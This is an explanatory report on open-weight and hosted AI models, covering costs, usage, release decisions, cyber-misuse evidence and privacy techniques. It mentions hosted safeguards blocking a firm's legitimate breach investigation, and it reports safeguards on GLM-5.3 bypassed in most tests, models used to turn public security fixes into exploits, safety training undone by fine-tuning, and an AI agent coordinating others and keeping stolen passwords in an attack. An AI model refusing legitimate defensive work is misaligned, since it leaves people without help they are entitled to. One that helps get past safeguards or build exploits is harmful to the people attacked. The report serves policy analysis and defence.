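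How much a lag matters depends on the work. If capability doubles every six months, the leading model is about 3.2 times as capable as an open model ten months behind it, which would matter in competitive work such as litigation. But the agency mostly has to meet a fixed standard. If Claude translated its contracts well enough in the spring, an open model that now matches that version of Claude is good enough too.

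But an overall score can hide large differences between tasks. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collects several comparisons involving Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. In blind votes on website code, K3 came first when it launched. On professional work graded by experts, Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The widest gap was in finding several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. An agency that translates long contracts must translate a term defined on page 3 the same way on page 300, so it should add a few very long documents to its private test passages before it relies on an open model.

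### What it costs to run one

The memory that a model's weights need is simple to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. They must fit in the fast memory attached to the chips, along with working space for every document in progress. A server with eight data-centre chips of 141 gigabytes each holds about 1.1 terabytes, so the model would need two of them. A server with eight newer chips of 288 gigabytes each holds 2.3 terabytes, which leaves about 0.9 terabytes for working space.

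Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights but uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. This greatly reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need a different 40 billion. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 still needs about 377 gigabytes.

Prices vary widely, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose the newer eight-chip server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, which works out to $125,000 a year. Electricity adds about $20,000 and half an engineer's time adds $75,000, for a total of $220,000 a year. Suppose the agency uses 240 million tokens a year, half of them output, counting its instructions and the model's reasoning. If a commercial host charges an average of $5 per million tokens for the same model, the agency pays $1,200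 a year. Its own server would be cheaper only if the agency used more than about 44 billion tokens a year, over 180 times as many.

Hosts can charge so little because they share each machine among many customers. Producing a token requires reading the model's weights from memory, and a host can read them once for many simultaneous requests. The agency's server would be idle most of the time, because at 103 tokens per second, the speed given for GLM-5.2, it would produce a year's output in about two weeks even if it handled one document at a time.

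| Option | Memory for weights | Cost in the example | Whom the agency depends on from day to day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on its own server | 1,400 GB | $220,000 a year | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 on a rented server | 1,400 GB | $960 a day | The cloud company |
| Kimi K3 from a commercial host | None of its own | $1,200 a year | The host, until it moves to another |
| A model with 31 billion weights on a workstation | 16 GB | $17,000 a year | Nobody |

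The second row assumes a rent of $40 an hour, which would be too expensive for translating contracts all year but makes sense in an emergency. In the earlier example, the agency lost $3,000 for each day without a model, so it could rent a whole server and still lose far less. But the agency would need to know how to load the model and to have tested its instructions on that model beforehand. A one-day rehearsal would cost $960 plus staff time.

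The workstation row assumes a $6,000 machine and a tenth of an engineer's time. Google's Gemma 4 31B is about the right size for that machine. This independence means accepting a weaker model. Mozilla puts the loss at 10 index points for a model that fits on one server, presumably an older server than the one in the example, and at 23 points for a model that fits on a single chip. The same Mozilla page shows the best open model only three points behind the closed leader. Moving from a data centre to a small machine therefore sacrifices much more capability than moving from a closed model to an open one.

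Small models improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch found that models able to run on consumer graphics chips were a year or less behind the best AI. Small hosted models are also very cheap. According to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), Z.ai said it would charge $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. At those prices, the agency's yearly bill would be $78. Savings on tokens will not justify a private machine, though confidentiality or fear of being cut off might.

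### How much people use them

The market shares that Brookings cited come from research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue on OpenRouter in 2025. OpenRouter is a gateway, a service that lets customers send requests to models from many developers through one account. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs another. Open-weight models' share on both gateways has risen sharply since that research.

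| Gateway and period | Open weights' share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives the July figures, and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) gives the August ones. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a higher figure of 62%, but this was a record that Vercel's gateway reached on 22 August, so it doesn't describe the whole month. By October the share had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). On OpenRouter, Tunguz found that open-weight models accounted for 69% of the tokens he could classify.

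In August, closed models had 44% of Vercel's tokens and 86% of the spending, so an average closed token cost almost eight times as much as an average open one. Customers paid that much because they still needed closed models for some work. Anthropic alone took 65% of July's spending with 30% of the tokens. A customer who sends a million routine messages to DeepSeek and its hardest programming work to Claude would count mainly as a user of open weights when measured by tokens, but would have the most trouble replacing Claude.

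The two gateways cover only part of the market. OpenRouter was handling over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion, according to a16z's *State of AI*. The gateways also miss users of the ChatGPT and Claude apps. People who choose a gateway tend to be developers who want to switch between models, so they probably use open weights more than other customers do. Other omissions lower the measured open-weight share. Vercel counts only four open-weight developers, all Chinese, and no traffic figures include models that people run on their own machines.

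Amazon and Microsoft also host many open models, but Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, had not seen either company report open models' share of its traffic. He calls all the existing measures "incredibly imprecise". The payments company Ramp tracks bills instead of tokens. Fortune reports that 6.1% of Ramp's customers that spent money on AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. This share is rising, like the gateways' figures, but it is far lower.

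Almost all the traffic in these figures runs on a host's computers, but users of open weights can take the same model and instructions to another host. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla counts as the first rise in an open model's list price. A customer who objected could look for another host with the same weights, whereas Claude's customers would have to change models if Anthropic raised its price.

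People who use gateways often switch models. Vercel looked at thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, and three in five had changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. When Fable 5 came back in July after the government's order, its traffic returned to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new to it. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown, so many of the first users may just have been trying it out, and the turnover doesn't show that they found something else.

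The gateway is also one more company that can see requests and close accounts. A customer who reaches ten models through a single gateway can lose access to all ten at once. Stripe, another payments company, agreed to buy OpenRouter in August.

Moving outside the gateways is harder. In a survey of developers for Mozilla, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. More respondents cited the cost of computing (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) or the difficulty of deployment (23%) than poor performance by open models (17%). Mozilla campaigns for open AI and may prefer to blame the tools rather than the models. But the answers fit the cost example, in which staff time made up a third of the bill for a private server and most of the bill for a workstation. Commercial hosts do much of this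 work for their customers.

### Whether there will be a next model

Kimi K3's weights fit on one ordinary disk, so keeping a copy costs almost nothing, and the agency could go back to the model in five years. By then, however, its competitors will have much better models. The agency needs a supply of new models, and nobody has promised to provide them.

That supply depends on few companies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of the most important open-weight releases. Those from 2023 and 2024 came from Meta, the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek, while all four from the first eight months of 2026 came from Z.ai or Moonshot. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, the use of open models is "brutally concentrated" in the few best ones because so many developers compete and users can switch immediately.

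New suppliers have appeared since. In October Mistral announced Large 4, and the American company Reflection AI released a model that roughly matched the Chinese ones, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Amazon followed with Ergo in December. Several companies have held the lead in open models since early 2025, so no single company's withdrawal would end the supply. The American government could still restrict three of these firms, and the Chinese government could restrict the leading ones. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it.

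In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so copies people have already downloaded would be safe. It also offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, but the next Kimi or GLM might still need approval, which officials could refuse.

Developers can also change their release policies for commercial reasons. Meta's Llama models once led the field, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. By October, Lambert was counting Muse among the open-weight families again. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept others, such as Qwen3-Max, behind an API. A company that spends heavily on training and then gives the weights away has to compete with hosts that paid nothing for the training.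 It may still release the weights to win users or weaken a rival that sells closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It also predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage by training directly on their users' feedback, which a developer gets much less of when other companies host its model.

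The licence can further limit the agency's alternatives. Epoch marks GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted, but Gemma 4 31B and the older Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted in use. Conditions on hosts deserve as much attention as conditions on users. If a licence let the agency run a model but barred other companies from selling access to it, the agency would have only the $220,000 option, not the $1,200 one. It should read the licence for each new version, since a developer can release one model without restrictions and attach conditions to its successor.

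David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that open models can be easier to examine, reuse and extend. But they argue that openness does not by itself spread power, because a few large companies still control the computing power, data and much of the software used to build models. These companies can even profit from openness when outsiders improve their models for free and build products that fit their systems. Mozilla's findings support part of this argument. None of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so outsiders could not rebuild any of them.

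Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, replies with examples of people who already use open AI for things they could not have done with a rented model. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. These are good examples of control that a distant provider can't take away. But they involve small models for particular jobs and don't show that anyone outside a few large companies can build a general model as good as Kimi K3.

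Like Rehak's criticism, the objection from Widder, Whittaker and West concerns control over building models more than control over running them. Controlling chips and data does not let a company read, alter or stop the copy on the farmer's phone. The agency would have less protection because it would probably rent an open model from a host, which could do all three until the agency switched hosts.

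## Choosing how to release a model that could be misused

The powers that let a provider cut off the translation agency also let it stop criminals. If someone uses Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, Anthropic may notice and can close the account, but nobody can cut off someone running a downloaded model. The developer of a dangerous model has to decide which of these risks to accept.

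A developer that starts by hosting a model can publish the weights later, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that developers should treat a capability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. But caution doesn't always favour keeping weights private, because hosting can also lead to harm that nobody can undo. If a small group used exclusive access to a model to seize power, publishing the weights afterwards would not remove that group from power.

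### From internal use to immediate release

The table lists a developer's main choices, from the one that gives it the most control to the one that gives it the least.

| Choice | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach | The developer alone gets the benefits |
| Vetted users only | Defenders can repair software before attackers get the model | The developer decides who counts as a defender |
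| General hosted access with safeguards | Most people can use the model, and the provider can detect misuse and improve the safeguards | The safeguards block some legitimate work, and the provider keeps all its powers |
| Weights published after a delay | Defenders get a head start, and users then get copies nobody can recall | Attackers get copies too |
| Weights published at once | Users and outside researchers are independent from the first day | Defenders have no time to prepare |

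Who gets vetted access depends heavily on who does the vetting. Baptista and Chen reported the Chinese developer Z.ai's argument that open-source programmers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. Z.ai has a commercial interest in saying so, but small firms do face the same attackers as large ones.

General hosted access reaches small firms, but safeguards can block their requests when they most need help, because someone investigating an attack asks many of the same questions as someone planning one. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, needed to investigate a breach that involved OpenAI's models. Safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so the company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

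Z.ai specifically trained the next version, GLM-5.3, to find security flaws. In August 2026, it gave selected security partners controlled access and withheld the weights for two weeks of testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models.

A developer can also try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Tse and colleagues report that filtering hazardous material out of the training data makes models much harder to retrain for harm than models trained only to refuse. The filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. But a user can still give such a model a dangerous document to work from. Filtering would probably work better for biology than for hacking, since finding flaws in code is part of ordinary programming.

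### Counting only the extra harm

Published weights increase danger only if they let people do harm they could not already do. Researchers call this extra harm marginal risk. An open model can translate a scam letter into fluent German, but free translation websites could do that years ago, so its marginal risk for this crime is close to zero.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues built a method around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst picks a specific threat and assesses how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then estimates how much open models add to the threat and how easily defences could adapt.

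People disagree about how much hackers can already do without these models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the bugs that models like Mythos find, but skilled researchers are scarce. Anthropic gave 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser to Mythos Preview, the restricted model it announced in April 2026. On its own, the model turned eight of them into working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw.

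The risk of releasing a model should be judged against what attackers can already get. Few criminals could use Mythos Preview, so an open model with similar skills would greatly increase what they could do, even if it did nothing that the best closed model could not.

Marginal risk can also be misleading when developers keep releasing models. If each open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say it added little, while the total danger keeps growing. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

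They also want developers to test the most dangerous version anyone could make from the weights. A few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Only a well-equipped team can retrain the largest models, but once one team has removed the safeguards, it can share the result with people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

A developer that never publishes its weights can delay the spread of a capability but probably can't prevent it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of making AI cheaper to train. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that developers who could already afford it can build more capable models with the same money. The richest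 developers therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and others follow. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that society should use this interval to prepare rather than try to stop the spread altogether.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the interval for hacking. It gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, some that a data analyst could do and others that required an expert, and allowed five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

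AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on the short tasks GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the long attack it matched ones released almost seven months earlier. Open models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results are better evidence of the gap between models than of how the models would perform against a well-guarded company.

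Other tests give similar figures. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 had roughly the hacking ability of a closed model from February. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months was for GLM-5.3 and used an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

Defenders have made good use of the head start. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after it got access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Vetted users together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the models failed to get past some of the browser's layered defences, partly because Mozilla had earlier changed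 the browser's design instead of fixing a series of similar flaws one at a time.

The blog post *a year to fix security*, by the programmer jyn, argues that the hard part comes after flaws are found, when the fixes have to be deployed. A hospital that never installs an update gets no benefit from the months its software supplier had to write it.

On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models reach that level six to seven months later, defenders have until about the summer of 2027 to prepare.

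### What attackers can do with open and hosted models

Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. An attacker who studies the fix can work out what was wrong and attack people who don't have the update yet. This used to take a lot of time and skill.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of whether GLM-5.3 could produce such exploits. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours per attempt and only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Anyone who opened the attacker's web page in one of these versions would have exposed files on their computer. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers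 spent about $100,000 on them.

The $1,000 excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or at least $17,000 per version, though an attacker who copied their set-up could avoid much of that spending. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The fix should make further attacks harder.

The study is good evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but weaker evidence that publishing its weights was the mistake. The researchers used the model through paid APIs, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped them, so an attacker would not have needed to download the weights. Hosting a model protects the public only if the host uses effective safeguards.

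Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, though Epoch AI's experience supports their finding about GLM-5.3. Publishing GLM-5.3 also removed the chance to correct the problem, because attackers could run their own copies even if every host improved its safeguards.

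Criminals use both open and hosted models. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, it attributed the attackers' lower costs to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers let criminals use hosted models without an account of their own. The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on each, so we can't tell from its report how many would have happened without open weights.

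The agency also found that these tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Attacks had changed mainly in speed, scale and cost. Those changes still matter, because a criminal who can cheaply try a thousand small firms will find the few that left something unsecured.

Whether AI will help attackers more than defenders in the long run is unclear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) quotes an NCSC official who thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines nine arguments for an attacker advantage and nine for a defender advantage, and finds no single answer.

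Evidence about hacking doesn't carry over well to biology. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the set. Models have improved a good deal since then, and trained biologists might get more out of them, so the trial doesn't show that publishing a current model's weights would be safe.

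Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that setting up a biological laboratory is also expensive, whereas an attacker can start using a ready-made language model for very little money. But an engineered pandemic could do far more damage than a browser attack, and a software update can't stop it. Even a small marginal risk in biology could therefore justify keeping a model's weights private.

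### Who should get the most capable models

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose sorting models into three tiers. Models for learning would have limited abilities, and anyone could download them or use them anonymously. Models for research and business would require registration, with stricter checks for more capable models. The most capable models would have no public weights, and only vetted organisations could use them, for approved purposes and with full records.

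A model would go in the highest tier indicated by any of its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, or its intended purpose and proven safety. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the tiers. This would give an outside authority the kind of control over access that Shevlane wanted.

Taken literally, however, the top tier includes every model at or near the frontier. The translation agency would need approval to use the latest Claude, though today it can buy access with a credit card. The rules would also restrict some abilities that a foreign developer might publish six months later. And a government that appointed the institute would have a new way to decide who may use AI.

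Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects restrictions like these to backfire unless people have a supervised alternative. Users would turn to foreign providers, informal channels and private copies, where nobody could check their use. The evidence includes a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. This shows that people get round workplace rules, but it provides little evidence about criminals, or about whether a ban would push many harmless users towards unsafe models.

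Restrictions can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, added hacking software to their list of controlled goods. According to Happe and colleagues, critics objected that the rules hindered routine research, including the sharing of newly found flaws across borders. The United States declined to adopt the original wording after researchers and software companies protested, and the final rules allowed harmless security work.

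Gomes adds that people can retrain some closed models through their developers' own services. In one experiment, ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undermine the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the provider of a hosted model can detect and stop such retraining, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

Tse and colleagues take a position between these two. They would let a developer publish weights if the model would pose an acceptable risk even without safeguards. If the risk were higher but tolerable, the developer should use hosting, vetted access or a staged release. If it were unacceptable, the developer should suspend the release. The framework also considers how well society can defend itself, so a model too dangerous to publish this year may be safe enough next year, once defenders have caught up.

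This is a sensible scheme, but Z.ai helped to write the framework, which presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Z.ai did give vetted partners access first. But the framework acknowledges that safety training is the only safeguard that remains after publication, and that attackers can often remove it easily. Defenders had only two weeks to prepare for such a model, which is little time. Almost two months after Z.ai had planned to publish the weights, GLM-5.3 could still break into the current version of Firefox.

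### A worked example

A developer can compare publishing its weights today with hosting the model, under safeguards, until somebody else publishes an equally capable one:

benefit of waiting = g × (h − b − p × a) − f

Here g is the number of months until an equal open model appears. The extra harm that public weights would cause each month is h, the marginal risk minus the harm defenders could prevent with the weights. The value of legitimate work lost each month is b. The chance each month that the controller abuses its power is p, and the damage this would do is a. The controller may be the developer or a government that commands it. The one-off cost of setting up the vetting and safeguards is f.

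The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an equally capable open model is six months away and public weights would cause $40 million of extra harm a month. The safeguards take up five hours a month for each of 20,000 security workers, at $100 an hour, so b is $10 million. The controller has a 0.5% chance each month of abusing its power and causing $2 billion of damage, so p × a is also $10 million. Setting up the safeguards costs $30 million.

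| Situation | Months until an equal open model | Extra harm per month | Monthly chance of abuse | Benefit of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | $40 million | 0.5% | $90 million | Host |
| Shorter lag | 1 | $40 million | 0.5% | −$10 million | Publish |
| Less extra harm | 6 | $20 million | 0.5% | −$30 million | Publish |
| Less trustworthy controller | 6 | $40 million | 2% | −$90 million | Publish |
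| Less trustworthy controller, more extra harm | 6 | $100 million | 2% | $270 million | Host |

In the starting case, hosting is better only if the lag is longer than 1.5 months and the monthly chance of abuse is below 1.25%. The last row could describe a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of contributing to a $100 billion disaster. With that much at stake, hosting is better even if people have good reason to distrust the controller.

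The developer should repeat the calculation as defenders repair their software. In the starting case, once the extra harm falls below $20 million a month, each further month of waiting does more harm than good. This is the argument for publishing after a delay, and it suggests that the delay's length should depend on how quickly repairs reach users.

The answer depends heavily on the least certain numbers. Nobody has a good estimate of p, and the people best placed to estimate h usually have a stake in the result. A company that sells hosted access has reason to think that public weights are dangerous and that its own power is safe, while a company that publishes weights has reason to think the opposite, so neither should supply the figures alone. The formula also assumes that the danger of abuse ends when users can switch to an equal open model. If the controller could use those six months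 to entrench itself, the value of a would have to be far higher than $2 billion.

Outside checks on the controller could also lower the chance of abuse. If they cut it from 2% to 0.5% a month in the fourth row, the benefit of waiting would rise from −$90 million to $90 million. Society could then spend up to $90 million on those checks and still do at least as well by hosting the model as by publishing its weights immediately.

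## Limiting the provider's control by technical means

Engineers can build some checks on a provider into the service itself, to prevent it from reading requests or from swapping models unnoticed. These measures protect users against different things. Hiding the translation agency's client documents from the provider, for example, would not stop the provider from closing the agency's account.

### Hiding who is asking

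A relay is a server, run by a separate company, that passes on requests without the sender's internet address. The agency's software first encrypts the request so that only the provider can read it. Neither company alone can then link the agency to the content of its request. This costs little and adds hardly any delay. The protection fails if the two companies compare records, or if the text itself identifies the sender, as a contract naming the agency's client might.

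The provider still needs to know that someone has paid. An anonymous credential proves that its holder may use the service without showing which customer it is. One way to make one is a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s. The customer picks a random number x as a token and disguises it with a second random number r. The provider checks the customer's account and signs the disguised number, and the customer then removes the disguise:

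disguised token = x × rᵉ mod n

provider's signature on it = xᵈ × r mod n

after dividing by r = xᵈ mod n

Here n and e are public, d is the provider's secret, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose n is 33, e is 3, d is 7, the token is 5 and r is 2. The provider receives 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and signs it by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28. The customer divides 28 by 2 to get 14. Anyone can check that 14 is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ leaves 5. When the customer later spends the token, the provider sees only 5 and 14, and cannot match them to the 7 and 28 in its records. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

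Each token works once, so the provider can limit a customer to, say, 1,000 requests a month. But it can't tell which tokens belong to the same customer, so it would miss an attacker who sent hundreds of variations of one forbidden request. Anonymous access therefore suits models that can do little harm. It also needs many customers, since a provider can easily guess who is asking if only three hold a certain credential. When enough customers hold the same credential, the provider has trouble singling one out for worse answers or stricter rules.

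### Hiding the text

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the customer can open. The customer doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware or staff to keep the text secret. But the calculations are much slower. The slowdown varies with the method and the model, but a factor of 1,000 or more is common for large neural networks. At a factor of 1,000, an answer that now takes 10 seconds would take almost three hours. Apple uses the technique for small jobs, such as looking up an unknown caller's number. Encryption would also limit the provider's safety checks, because its classifiers could calculate a danger score but only the customer could read it.

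Confidential computing is much faster because the machine decrypts the text and works on it normally, inside a sealed part of the chip that the machine's operator cannot read. The agency's software would use it as follows:

1. The chip loads a program into the sealed part and encrypts that part's memory with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. The chip measures the program by calculating its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
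3. The agency's software sends a random number. The chip signs this number, the measurement and a new public key, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is the remote attestation, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old one.
4. The agency's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of programs it accepts.
5. If they match, it encrypts the document with the new public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

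The developer's weights can reach the machine in the same way. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a mutual check, after which the sealed part of the machine receives the developer's key and only that part can read the weights. The machine's owner then cannot copy the weights or the customer's text. Large models run mainly on graphics chips, so the seal has to cover those too. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed giving each of these chips its own cryptographic identity, so that a user's device could encrypt a request for the specific chips that would answer it.

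The best-known early example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends each request through a relay run by another company, and only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has listed publicly. Apple says the servers keep nothing after they answer, and it publishes the software so that outsiders can inspect it. Google followed in 2025 with Private AI Compute, which does much the same for its Gemini models. Meta also has a version in use, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. These systems mainly serve the companies' own consumer products, so the agency couldn't simply send its contracts to one.

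The user still has to trust other parties, which is a harder problem than speed, since the seal often slows a large model by less than a tenth. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists the chip's manufacturer, the companies that run the relays, and the systems that monitor for abuse. An attestation also proves only which program is running. A program that copied every document into a log would pass the check if it were on the agency's list, so somebody competent has to read the code. Researchers have also repeatedly published ways to extract secrets from sealed hardware, some of which require physical access to the machine, which its operator has.

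Updates are another weak point. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists them among the unsolved problems, along with incidents and appeals. Every update changes the measurement. If the provider urgently needs to fix a dangerous flaw, it can either wait for thousands of customers to approve the new version or have their software accept its updates automatically. Automatic acceptance is more practical, but it returns much of the control to the provider.

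### Looking for misuse without holding the records

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are designed to detect misuse spread over many requests while leaving the text in storage the customer controls. Both are now in service for some business customers.

In OpenAI's scheme, automated software reads related requests together. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), when the software raises an alert, the customer gets it in full, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the text. OpenAI now documents the scheme as an option for API customers it has approved for zero data retention, who must first set up their own storage. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing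 to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans are excluded.

If OpenAI withdraws zero retention from a customer for a particular model, one option is to keep the customer's text in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. OpenAI promises that no person will review these logs unless the law requires it, which implies that someone could open them if a court ordered it.

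*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scheme was in public beta by late November 2026. It works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft is still to come. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team to investigate, which contains no prompts or answers. As an example of what such monitoring is meant to catch, Pogorelec describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave tasks to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

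Anthropic describes storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption with the customer's own keys, and review without Anthropic's staff as separate options, so an organisation that wants all of them must switch on each one. Anthropic charges nothing extra, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage. Organisations apply through a form, but filling it in does not guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

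The two companies send their alerts to different people. Anthropic's go to the customer, which works well if someone has stolen the customer's key or an agent has exceeded its instructions, but badly if the customer is the attacker. Vetting reduces that risk, and Anthropic's live classifiers still check each request. OpenAI's category and severity signal works better against a malicious customer, but it lets OpenAI punish a customer over text that none of its staff have read.

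*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written before either scheme was in use, objects that the provider's software must unlock the text to scan it. A promise that employees can't see the text is therefore weaker than a promise that the provider's systems can't. At the time, neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for flagging a request. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper, but that is the company's own account. Remote attestation could answer much of the objection to scanning by proving to customers that the scanning program sends out only alerts.

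*Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) also objects that Anthropic's plan still leaves a copy of the text. Plain zero retention would remove the agency's documents after processing, but the new scheme would keep a month of them in the agency's own cloud account, where a hacker might find them or a court might demand them. For a bank with a good security team, that is clearly better than leaving them with Anthropic, but a small agency might be worse at protecting them than Anthropic is.

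Some organisations need secrecy more than they need the best model. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under the original 30-day rule because that would have exposed its private questions.

### Proving that the model is the same

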